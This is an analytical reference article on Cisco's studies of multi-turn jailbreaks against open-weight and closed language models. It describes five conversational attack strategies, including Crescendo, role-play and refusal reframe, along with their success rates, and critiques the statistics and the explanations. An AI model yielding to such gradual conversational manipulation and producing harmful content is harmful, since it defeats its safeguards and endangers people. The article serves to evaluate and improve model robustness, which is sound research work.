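# Amy Chang and Cisco on Multi-Turn Jailbreaks of Open-Weight Models

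## What Cisco tested and how

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), by Amy Chang, Nicholas Conley and colleagues at the networking company Cisco, tests how easily attackers can get eight freely downloadable language models to give answers that safety training should prevent. A single hostile prompt succeeded 13.11% of the time on average, while attackers who could continue the conversation and adapt to the model's replies succeeded 64.21% of the time.

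Chang leads Cisco's AI Threat Intelligence and Security Research team. The team studies attacks on AI systems and uses what it learns in the company's AI security products, according to a conference talk by Chang (2026), *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*. She previously worked in cybersecurity operations at JPMorgan Chase, on the staff of a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee and as a US Navy intelligence officer, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that later made her a senior fellow. Her co-author, Conley, is a researcher on Cisco's AI Defense product. Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan and Adam Swanda also contributed.

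### The basic terms

Developers train a chat model in roughly two stages. The model first learns to predict text from a huge collection, and further training then shapes how it answers people, including which requests it should refuse. This learned tendency to refuse makes up the model's built-in safeguards. A guardrail is a separate filter or monitor added by whoever deploys the model.

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output). People who run their own copy don't have to add guardrails, so the model's built-in safeguards may be its only protection, and a determined user can remove even those with further training. According to Cisco, the leading American, Chinese and European open-weight models had together been downloaded around 400 million times by August 2025 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone.

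A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its safety training was meant to prevent. People often confuse this with prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source overrides the deployer's instructions. Prompt injection works because language models cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, as *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it. Leaks are a typical result. In 2023, a prompt injection got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that set its behavior.

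Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classified jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison called a misclassification. Chang and her co-authors link their results to one public threat catalogue's entry for jailbreaks and another's for prompt injection. Most of what they describe is jailbreaking, but a model that reveals its system prompt also fails their test.

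In a single-turn attack, the attacker sends one adversarial prompt and gets one response. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker adapts each message to the model's earlier replies. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that another language model scored as having achieved their harmful aim. Chang and her co-authors define the "security gap" as the multi-turn rate minus the single-turn rate, in percentage points.

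### The eight models

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 123 billion | July 2024 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | 70 billion | December 2024 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 14 billion | December 2024 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | Google | 1 billion | March 2025 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 33 billion | April 2025 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 106 billion (12 billion active) | July 2025 |
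| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 21 billion (3.6 billion active) | August 2025 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion (37 billion active) | August 2025 |

("Active" parameters are the ones a model uses for any given piece of text; the other five models use all of theirs.)

Newer models have since superseded all eight. Meta had already released Llama 4 in April 2025, before the test came out. The models also differ widely in size. Google's is by far the smallest, although the Gemma 3 family goes up to 27 billion parameters. Each developer has only one model in the set, and Chang and colleagues leave comparisons between sizes in the same family for later research.

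They ran the tests with AI Validation, a commercial Cisco product that automatically attacks a customer's models and is part of a product line that also includes guardrails. They tested the models without guardrails, though the documentation is a little imprecise about this. It describes the exercise as a "black box" engagement in which existing guardrails, "if any", were not disclosed beforehand. According to the documentation, the queries went either to local copies or to API endpoints, meaning copies hosted by someone else, who can add filters. Writing in 2026 about Cisco's later public leaderboard, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley acknowledged that some cloud providers may apply filters that testers cannot switch off. If that happened in 2025, it would have made the affected models look safer than they are.

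### The single-turn test

Cisco gave each model 1,024 prompts from its proprietary database. Chang and colleagues describe the selection as both random and balanced across types of threat and technique, which presumably means random within each type. Of the prompts, 65 asked for malicious code, and 21 used what Cisco classes as complex jailbreaks, such as layered disguises for a request.

The testers sent a prompt and recorded the response as a success or a failure, without any follow-up. A model failed if it produced harmful content, revealed private information, or otherwise bypassed restrictions meant to prevent misuse. It passed if it refused, kept to its restrictions, or answered a harmless version of the request.

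With 1,024 prompts per model, the overall single-turn rates are statistically fairly precise. A rate of 13% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The finer breakdowns are much less precise. Cisco divides its threats into 102 subthreats, so if the prompts were spread evenly, each model received about ten per subthreat. One different answer would then change a model's rate on that subthreat by about ten percentage points.

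Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Chang and her co-authors note that an attacker could resend a prompt until it worked, and they propose sending each one three or five times in future tests. A single-turn rate of 13% therefore applies only to an attacker who sends each prompt once.

### The multi-turn test

For the conversations Cisco wrote 96 harmful aims in advance, in areas such as stealing data and spreading misinformation. An automated attacker pursued each aim with five strategies. In general terms, and drawing on the descriptions in VentureBeat:

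- **Crescendo** starts with innocuous requests and escalates gradually.
- **Information decomposition and reassembly** splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts and later combines the answers.
- **Role-play** sets up a persona or fictional scene in which the harmful output seems normal.
- **Contextual ambiguity** keeps the framing vague, so that the purpose of the request is hard to recognize.
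- **Refusal reframe** responds to a refusal by presenting the request again with a different justification.

The attacker was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. It wrote an opening message, then based each later message on the target model's previous reply. Conversations averaged 5 to 10 turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored how harmful the responses were, and an attack counted as successful if the conversation achieved its aim.

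Chang and colleagues used a different set of aims and techniques for the multi-turn conversations than for the 1,024 single-turn prompts, and they name GPT-3.5 Turbo as the scorer only for the conversations. The gap between the single-turn and multi-turn results therefore mixes the effect of having a conversation with any other differences between the two sets of attacks. A cleaner experiment would pursue the same aims both ways and use the same scorer throughout.

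### What the scorer can get wrong

Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow. Trend Micro's *LLM as a Judge* describes the two main options for grading as human reviewers and other language models. Cisco chose a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it was old by November 2025 and weaker than nearly all of the models whose answers it was grading.

The scorer could count failed attacks as successes. If it judges by tone, it may mark a reply as compliant when the model cheerfully agrees to a request but gives only generic advice, or writes a story whose villain describes a crime without usable detail. It could also miss real successes, such as when the harmful content is scattered over several replies or consists of working code that the scorer cannot interpret.

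Using one model in both roles makes this worse, because the attacker and the scorer tend to make the same mistakes. If GPT-3.5 Turbo mistakes a vague answer for a harmful one, it will probably stop pressing for more as the attacker and record a success as the scorer. Chang and her co-authors write that the dual role "ensured objective, automated assessment". It did make the scoring uniform, which helps when comparing eight models, but they don't report checking the scores against human judgments.

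However, testing with a weak attacker probably understates the danger, since a more capable model should be better at steering a conversation. Cisco has moved to much stronger attackers. In *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced that Cisco was adding one of Anthropic's most capable models to Cisco AI Defense.

A rough calculation suggests that scoring errors don't account for the whole result. Suppose the true multi-turn rate were no higher than the single-turn average of 13.11%, and that the scorer never missed a real success. To report 64.21%, it would have to mark about 59% of the failed conversations as successes. That is worse than tossing a coin, which seems unlikely even for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Smaller errors are plausible, though, and they could shift individual models by different amounts if the scorer is biased toward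 some writing styles.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a disclaimer, which says that the results "may include false positives and negatives" and that rerunning the tests may not be straightforward or give identical outcomes. Outsiders would struggle to rerun them because the prompt database is private and Cisco has since completely redesigned AI Validation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a 2026 follow-up on 15 closed models, whose parameters are not public, Conley and Chang likewise reused the success labels from Cisco's evaluation pipeline without judging the outcomes again. They tell readers not to treat the success rate as an absolute rate of harm. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) cautions more generally against using such rates uncritically to evaluate how well a model withstands attacks.

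### How many conversations?

The number of multi-turn tests is unclear. Chang and colleagues report a total of 499 conversations "across all models", an average of about 62 for each of the eight models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models* also gives 499 as the study's total. But testing 96 aims with five strategies each would take 480 conversations per model, or 3,840 for all eight.

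The published percentages are inconsistent with the smaller figure, at least if each conversation counted once. Mistral Large-2's multi-turn rate is 92.78%, but with 62 conversations, 57 successes would give 91.94% and 58 would give 93.55%. An uneven split of conversations among the models would not explain the discrepancy either. The published rates require at least 131 conversations each for Llama (87.02%) and Phi-4 (54.20%), 123 for Qwen3 (86.18%), and 122 for GLM-4.5-Air (48.36%). Those four models alone would need 507 conversations, more than the stated total for all eight.

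So 499 is more likely to be the number per model. The follow-up weakly supports this, since Conley and Chang count 6,986 multi-turn attacks on 15 models, or about 466 each, which is also close to 480.

Even this reading doesn't quite fit the reported percentages. No whole number of successes out of 499 or 480 gives Llama's 87.02%. The 94.78% success rate of contextual ambiguity against Mistral Large-2 requires at least 115 attempts, but there were only 96 aims to attempt. Cisco may have run some attacks more than once, or the percentages may be based on the scorer's verdicts on individual replies instead of whole conversations. All eight single-turn rates do correspond to a whole number of successes out of 1,024.

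The uncertainty matters most for comparisons between models. With 62 conversations, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and with 499 it would be about 4. If the percentages instead count several replies from the same conversation, the true margin is harder to work out because those replies are not independent. The jump from 13% to 64% is far too large for this uncertainty to explain. But a buyer can't tell whether Llama or Qwen3 is safer from a difference of less than one point.

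## How much more often multi-turn attacks succeeded, and why

All eight models failed more often in multi-turn conversations than on single prompts, but the increase varied greatly. The rates below come from Chang and colleagues, and the ratio is the multi-turn rate divided by the single-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.5 | 6.8 |
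| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.8 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.3 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.6 | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.9 | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.9 | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% | 51.1 | 4.9 |

Chang and colleagues put the increase at "2x to 10x". The ratios calculated from the published rates run from 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4, so the 2x is rounded up and no model reaches 10x. Phi-4's ratio is uncertain because only 65 of the 1,024 single prompts worked on it. Even if Cisco held 480 conversations with Phi-4, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 7 to 11.

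The gap and the ratio rank the models differently. Mistral Large-2 has the second-largest gap but the second-smallest ratio, while Phi-4 has the fifth-largest gap and the largest ratio. Neither measures how safe a model is. A model that failed every single-turn and multi-turn test would have a gap of zero, and Mistral has a smaller gap than Qwen3 even though it did worse on both kinds of test.

Gemma's gap also looks smaller because the model did poorly on single-turn attacks. If it had resisted single prompts as well as Phi-4 did, it would have been a safer model, but its gap would have been 19.5 points instead of 10.5. The multi-turn rate itself is a better measure of the risk from persistent attackers.

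Press coverage mixed up averages with the worst case. VentureBeat wrote that attack success rates "climb from 13% to 92%" when attackers keep going, and the claim that models block "just 8%" of persistent attacks came from the same comparison. The 13% is the average for all eight models, but the 92% is for Mistral Large-2 alone, which started at 22%. On average, the models blocked 36% of multi-turn attacks, and Gemma blocked 74%.

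### Margins of error

The margins of error given earlier use the standard 95% formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of independent trials. For rates near 50%, the margin is about 12 points with 62 conversations and 4 to 5 points with 480. The number of conversations per model is unclear, so any comparison of multi-turn rates has to allow for both margins.

Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek failed in about 80% of conversations or more, and the other four models failed in 54% or fewer. This division holds whether each model had 480 conversations or 62. Among the four that failed less often, GPT-OSS-20b clearly did better than Phi-4, and Gemma clearly did better than GPT-OSS-20b, with 480 conversations each. With 62, either difference could be chance. GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-4 are too close to separate even with 480.

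### Results by strategy

For most models, the attacker's choice of strategy made little difference. Gemma had the lowest rate and Mistral the highest under all five.

| Strategy | Average of eight models | Gemma (lowest) | Mistral (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual ambiguity | 65.7% | 30.55% | 94.78% |
| Information decomposition and reassembly | 65.4% | 25.51% | 95.00% |
| Refusal reframe | 65.1% | 32.56% | 89.15% |
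| Crescendo | 63.7% | 23.90% | 92.69% |
| Role-play | 61.7% | 19.80% | 92.44% |

The strategies' average success rates differ by only 4 points. Within a single model, the gap between the most and least effective strategy ranges from 4 points for GLM-4.5-Air to 15 for DeepSeek. Switching models with the same strategy can change the rate by 57 to 73 points.

Much of the variation between strategies within a model could be noise. With 96 aims per strategy, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. If Cisco ran only 499 conversations in total, each strategy got about a dozen per model, and the differences mean very little.

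Refusal reframe was the least effective strategy against Mistral, Llama and Qwen3, and the most effective against Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma. This may be because a model that seldom refuses leaves few refusals to reframe.

Each of Cisco's five multi-turn strategies succeeded, on average, more than four times as often as the single prompts. This breakdown is useful because an overall increase can come from a single kind of attack. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of payment authorization by AI agents, one attack type went from 1 success in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts, while the other six types barely changed.

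### More attempts or weaker safeguards?

Chang and colleagues attribute the increase to "models' inability to maintain contextual defenses over extended dialogues". In their account, a model's built-in safeguards work at first but fail as the conversation goes on. The increase could also come from the extra attempts a longer conversation gives an attacker. Even if a model's safeguards never weakened, it would be more likely to fail at least once in ten attempts than in one.

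A simple calculation (this reference's, not Cisco's) gives an idea of how much extra attempts could raise the success rate. Suppose each turn were an independent try that succeeded at the single-turn rate p. The model would withstand k tries in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the attacker would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cisco's conversations averaged 5 to 10 turns, so the table uses 5 and 10 tries.

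| Model | Calculated, 5 tries | Calculated, 10 tries | Observed multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate (13.11%) | 50% | 75% | 64% |
| Mistral Large-2 | 71% | 92% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 60% | 84% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | 74% | 86% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 63% | 86% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | 28% | 48% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32% | 54% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 28% | 48% | 40% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 56% | 81% | 26% |

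About seven independent tries, each with a 13% chance of success, would produce roughly the observed average of 64%, and seven is well within the range. So the increase from 13% to 64% doesn't by itself show that safeguards weaken during a conversation.

The fit for individual models is mixed. DeepSeek, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-OSS-20b fall within their ranges, and Mistral and Llama are just above theirs. Qwen3 failed 12 percentage points more often than expected even from ten tries. Gemma is the big exception. Its single-turn rate is close to Llama's, but it failed in 26% of conversations, compared with 87% for Llama, so the single-turn test doesn't detect whatever separates the two models.

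The calculation is crude, and most of its flaws overstate the effect of extra attempts. Attempts are not independent, because a model that has refused a request once will often refuse it again. Early turns may also be harmless, especially in Crescendo, so a ten-turn conversation might contain only a few real attempts.

The chance of success also varies from prompt to prompt. According to VentureBeat, the most vulnerable of Cisco's subthreats, malicious infrastructure operations, had a success rate of 38.8% across the eight models, about three times the single-turn average. In the extreme case where 13% of requests always worked and the rest never did, trying each request ten times would achieve no more than trying it once. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built this variation into their model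 of repeated attacks. Using 100 samples, they predicted success rates after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

Cisco used different prompts for its single-turn and multi-turn tests, which could have made the measured gap between them too large or too small. Several 2026 studies made better-controlled comparisons by keeping the harmful aims or the number of attempts the same.

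In *SoK*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) found that repeating a refused request raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points over asking once, while an organized conversation about the same request raised it by 39 to 62 points. On Llama 3.3-70B, one of the four models they tested, the success rate was 5% for asking once, 9% for repeating and 44% for the organized conversation. This is fairly strong evidence that repetition alone doesn't explain Cisco's result.

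In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the success rates of three of five published attack methods fell by 12 to 36 points when all five had the same tight limit on exchanges, retries and restarts. The other two changed much less. An attack success rate therefore depends partly on how much searching the testers allow, as well as on the scorer.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful aims and found that the difference in success rate grew with the number of turns, reaching 44.8 points in one category. But the benchmark keeps conversations that had already worked on other models, which probably biases the comparison in favor of multi-turn attacks.

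*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, which none of these three results shows. Salmani and Lewis had a second copy of each model play a persistent user and scored every reply separately. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first. It would have stayed flat if the chance of failure per turn were constant. GPT-OSS-20b, one of the eight models Cisco tested, showed the same decline.

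The decline continued even when the simulated user's messages became less overtly harmful, which suggests that the accumulated history matters. But Salmani and Lewis used only three models and two harmful requests, and they kept scoring after a model had already complied. Some of the decline may therefore reflect how models behave after a first failure, whereas Cisco's test measures whether an attack succeeds at all. Salmani and Lewis caution that they cannot separate the effect of conversation length from the effects of repetition and earlier concessions.

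Other findings suggest that length is not the main cause. *PsychoPass* (2026) collected attacks that used the Crescendo strategy with a limit of eight turns. Of these, 69.6% succeeded, and the successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. If the chance of success had been the same on every turn, with the same overall success rate, successful attacks would have taken 3.7 turns on average, so there is no sign that success came disproportionately late. Some conversation history even makes models more cautious. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an earlier harmless exchange made all nine models tested less likely to comply with the next request.

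Chang and colleagues are probably right that a conversation does more for the attacker than allow extra tries. But the phrase "extended dialogues" puts too much emphasis on length, at least for conversations of 5 to 10 turns. How the attacker uses the turns seems to matter more than how many there are.

### The 2026 test of closed models

The follow-up by Conley and Chang, published in May 2026, covered 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They used 30,090 single-turn prompts, or 2,006 per model, and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The five strategies were the same as in 2025. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

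| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.19% | 11.16% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.2 |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.1 |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.7 |

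As in 2025, the model affected attack success far more than the strategy did. Average success rates ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play, while the most and least resistant models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points within each strategy. Role-play had been the least effective strategy on average against the open-weight models, so the ranking of strategies differed between the two tests.

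These rates cannot be compared directly with the 2025 rates. Conley and Chang measure success per attack, with nearly five attacks per conversation, whereas Chang and colleagues describe their measure as success per conversation. An attacker who makes five attempts in a conversation needs only one to work, so counting by conversation would probably have given higher rates for the closed models. Eight of the 15 had multi-turn rates below 17%, lower than any open-weight model in 2025, but the change in counting could explain some of the difference.

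Amazon's Nova models are the most informative part of the test, because attacks on all three succeeded less often in multi-turn conversations than with single prompts. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) opens by saying that success rates "climb sharply across every model in the cohort", but its figures for Nova 2 Lite contradict this.

Extra attempts and weakening safeguards could not make a success rate fall. The likelier explanation is that Cisco's two tests probe different weaknesses. Conley and Chang deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and the single-turn failures were concentrated in a few ways of disguising a request. A model vulnerable to those disguises would do badly on single prompts but could still resist an attacker who uses other methods in conversation. As in 2025, the gap partly reflects Cisco's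 choice of prompts.

Chang drew a stronger conclusion in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, saying that single-turn scores show how a model performs "in scenarios that attackers don't use". That goes too far, because two of the Nova models failed on more than 60% of single prompts, and an attacker would have no reason to ignore a method that works so often.

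The 2025 paper describes a "systemic inability of current open-weight models" to maintain safeguards over long interactions. The closed-model results suggest that this weakness is not limited to open-weight models. At least 10 of the 15 closed models failed more often under multi-turn attack than under single-turn attack, and two had gaps of more than 50 points. Help Net Security describes multi-turn vulnerability as "a structural property of the current frontier".

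Finding out whether open-weight models are worse than closed ones on average would require running the same test on both. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) does this on a small scale for AI agents that use tools, measuring how often a model that first refuses a harmful request later carries it out. The rate was 10% or less for the open-weight Llama 3.3-70B and for the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 47% for the closed Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for the open-weight Mistral Large 3. Llama's low rate is surprising given its 87% failure rate in Cisco's conversations, although *BLINDSPOT* counts only cases where the model refused at first.

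## Whether developers' alignment choices explain the differences

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their developers' priorities. They say Meta, Alibaba and Mistral put capability first and left much of the safety work to whoever deploys the model. The gap between multi-turn and single-turn attack success rates is above 70 percentage points for all three developers' models. They say Google and OpenAI had a "stronger security and safety posture", and the gaps for those developers' models are 11 and 33 points, respectively.

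Chang and colleagues propose slightly different mechanisms for different developers. Alibaba trained Qwen to be broadly helpful, and attackers can exploit that helpfulness by presenting a request as research or fiction. Meta gave Llama decent basic safeguards, but nothing that enforces a safety policy across a whole conversation unless the deployer adds it.

They state this more firmly in some places than in others. In the executive summary, they "infer" that alignment strategies "may factor into" resistance to jailbreaks. A later heading reads "Alignment Approach Drives Security Gaps", though the text beneath it returns to "we infer". In the analysis, they write that Gemma's small gap "hints at" stronger safeguards, and in the conclusion that the results "reflected which labs invested in multi-turn alignment". In a 2026 post on Cisco's blog, Conley wrote that the earlier research "showed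 that alignment strategies significantly impact security".

The 2025 test could not show that developers' alignment choices explain the differences between models. Chang and colleagues compared finished models and then looked for an explanation in what the developers had written about them, so their argument depends heavily on those documents.

### What the developers wrote

Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* model card partly supports the account. Meta says developers are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", a phrase Chang and colleagues quote, and adds that its models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation". Meta also supplies separate guard models such as Llama Guard 3, which filters the main model's inputs and outputs.

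But Meta also describes plenty of safety work on the model itself. It fine-tuned Llama on borderline and adversarial prompts and ran repeated red-team exercises, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. One stated aim of the safety training was "to reduce the developer workload to deploy safe AI systems", which is close to the opposite of leaving safety to deployers. Meta also put "great emphasis" on how the model handles harmless requests it might wrongly refuse. Training a model to avoid such refusals could also make it easier to persuade to answer harmful requests, but this is a guess.

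Google's documentation fits its label less well. Chang and colleagues quote the phrases "rigorous safety protocols" and "low risk level", but neither appears in the safety section of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). They may come from Google's model card. The safety section describes filtering the training data and then fine-tuning with the same two general methods Meta used, supervised examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Google tested the models on synthetic adversarial queries and had people label the answers. It reports a low violation rate but gives no figure.

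That section doesn't mention multi-turn safety training or testing, so it doesn't support the claim that Google invested in alignment that carries across conversations. Google DeepMind chose a "streamlined set of evaluations" for Gemma 3, reasoning that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about weaker ones. The 1-billion-parameter model in Cisco's study may therefore have been tested less thoroughly than the larger Gemma 3 models. Google also calls for a "system-level approach" to safety, much as Meta does. Without Cisco's results, it would be hard to tell from the two documents which developer put safety first.

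OpenAI fits the safety-first label better. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data and used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. It also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model for harmful purposes to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. But OpenAI warns that some deployers will need extra safeguards to match the protection around its own products.

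Chang and colleagues write that their GPT-OSS-20b results were roughly consistent with the jailbreak scores in OpenAI's model card, which run from 0.960 to 0.982. They call these scores refusal rates, but OpenAI measured the share of responses that were not unsafe, which also includes harmless answers. The scores imply failure rates of 1.8% to 4.0%. Cisco's single-turn rate of 6.35% is somewhat above that range, but its multi-turn rate of 39.66% is about ten times the top of it. Only the single-turn rate is comparable, because OpenAI made its tests by inserting known jailbreaks into existing requests.

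Another, more relevant table in the card gives OpenAI's results on a harder set of "highly multi-turn" conversations modeled on real use. GPT-OSS-20b scored between 0.656 and 0.951, depending on the type of content. The lowest score was for nonviolent illicit requests and means about a third of the responses to those requests were unsafe. OpenAI's own figures already suggested that the model was weaker in conversation than the jailbreak scores implied.

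Chang and colleagues also say that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral "did not acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports". They contradict this for Mistral by quoting a limitations notice in which the company bluntly acknowledges that its model "does not have any moderation mechanisms". The notice is the best documentary evidence for the capability-first reading, although it can't mean that the model has no safeguards at all, since Mistral Large-2 withstood 78% of the single prompts.

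For Alibaba and DeepSeek, the inference relies on what the companies did not write, which is weak evidence of how they trained their models. Qwen3 failed on fewer single prompts than Gemma did, so Alibaba evidently trained it to refuse some requests, whether or not the company wrote about it. The DeepSeek report that Chang and colleagues cite dates from 2024 and covers V3, an earlier model than the v3.1 they tested.

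In the same passage they credit Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft with steps to reduce malicious fine-tuning. The documents provide little support for this. OpenAI measured the danger of malicious fine-tuning and says determined attackers could remove the model's refusals. Meta's license forbids users to remove safety measures, which is a legal restriction rather than a technical one. In its safety section, Google stresses that releasing weights is irreversible but describes no defense against fine-tuning.

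Releasing a separate guard model doesn't distinguish the developers either. Meta released Llama Guard and Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, which fits the idea that both companies expect deployers to handle safety. But Google also released one, described in *Safer and Multimodal*, and so did OpenAI.

The documents partly match the results. The three developers that Chang and colleagues describe as silent on safety made three of the four models with the highest multi-turn rates. If the eight models were ranked at random, those three would all land in the top four about 7% of the time. Llama is the exception, because its developer wrote at length about safety and it still failed in 87% of conversations.

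### Size fits the results even better

The eight models differ in much more than their developers' priorities. The table below sorts them by active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Multi-turn rate | How Chang and colleagues describe the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 123 billion | 92.78% | Capability first |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 87.02% | Capability first |
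| DeepSeek v3.1 | 37 billion | 79.65% | Silent on safety |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 billion | 86.18% | Capability first |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 54.20% | In neither group |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 12 billion | 48.36% | In neither group |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3.6 billion | 39.66% | Safety first |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 1 billion | 25.86% | Safety first |

Ranking the models by active parameters gives almost the same order as ranking them by multi-turn rate, with only DeepSeek and Qwen3 out of order. Of the 40,320 ways to arrange eight models, only eight match this closely. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because total parameters fit noticeably worse and it is easy to pick the better measure after seeing the results. Still, size accounts for Phi-4 and GLM-4.5-Air, which the explanation based on developers' priorities leaves out. Microsoft discussed safety, according to Chang and colleagues, and Zhipu ran safety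 benchmarks and admitted "room for improvement", yet both models have mid-range multi-turn rates.

Every model in the capability-first group has at least 33 billion active parameters, and both models in the safety-first group have fewer than 4 billion. With only one model per developer, these results cannot be used to separate the effect of alignment choices from the effect of model size.

Gemma, the main example of a safety-first model, may resist long attacks partly because it can't do what the attacker wants. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores about 25%, Google DeepMind reports 38.8% for the 1B model and 76.9% for the 27B. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they score 5.0% and 39.0%. If a model agrees to write malicious code but produces something useless, the attack has failed, and a competent scorer would record it the same way as a refusal. Chang and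 colleagues don't report how many of Gemma's successful defenses were refusals.

Incapacity can't fully explain Gemma's resistance to attacks in conversation. The 1B model scores 80.2% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, so it can carry out simple requests. Its context window of 32,000 tokens (word fragments) should easily hold a conversation of 5 to 10 turns. It can also produce harmful content when asked once. Chang and colleagues break down success rates by type of technique, and Gemma did badly on two of them. Context manipulation succeeded 33.7% of the time, close to the 35.8% for Mistral. Semantic manipulation succeeded 28.9% of the time, slightly more often than against Qwen3 or DeepSeek. The rates for GPT-OSS-20b were 5.1% and 5.9%. Given this gap, it is hard to describe the two safety-first models as sharing one approach that works.

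Release dates explain less of the difference. Mistral Large-2 is the oldest model and did worst, but Llama and Phi-4 came out in the same month and their multi-turn rates are 33 points apart. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek v3.1 also share a release month, and their rates are 40 points apart. Age could still matter among models from the same developer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, in tests without filters.

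### Cisco's second test of GPT-OSS

In 2026 Conley tested four OpenAI models for Cisco. Two were the standard GPT-OSS models, with 21 billion and 117 billion total parameters. The other two were "safeguard" versions, which OpenAI had trained further to label content according to a written policy.

| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b, 2025 test | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.3 |
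| GPT-OSS-20b, 2026 test | 14.17% | 79.59% | 65.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% | 74.3 |
| GPT-OSS-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% | 66.2 |

GPT-OSS-20b did far worse than it had in 2025. Its single-turn and multi-turn rates both at least doubled, and the gap between them grew from 33 points to 65. Conley doesn't mention the earlier result or explain the change. The 40-point rise in the multi-turn rate is too large to be chance, even if the 2025 figure came from only 62 conversations.

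The most likely reason is that the test got harder. Another possible reason is how Cisco ran the model. GPT-OSS has three reasoning levels, which control how much it works through a problem before answering, and neither Cisco document gives the level used. OpenAI also stresses that the model needs a particular chat format to perform at its best, and that multi-turn conversations should leave out its reasoning from earlier turns.

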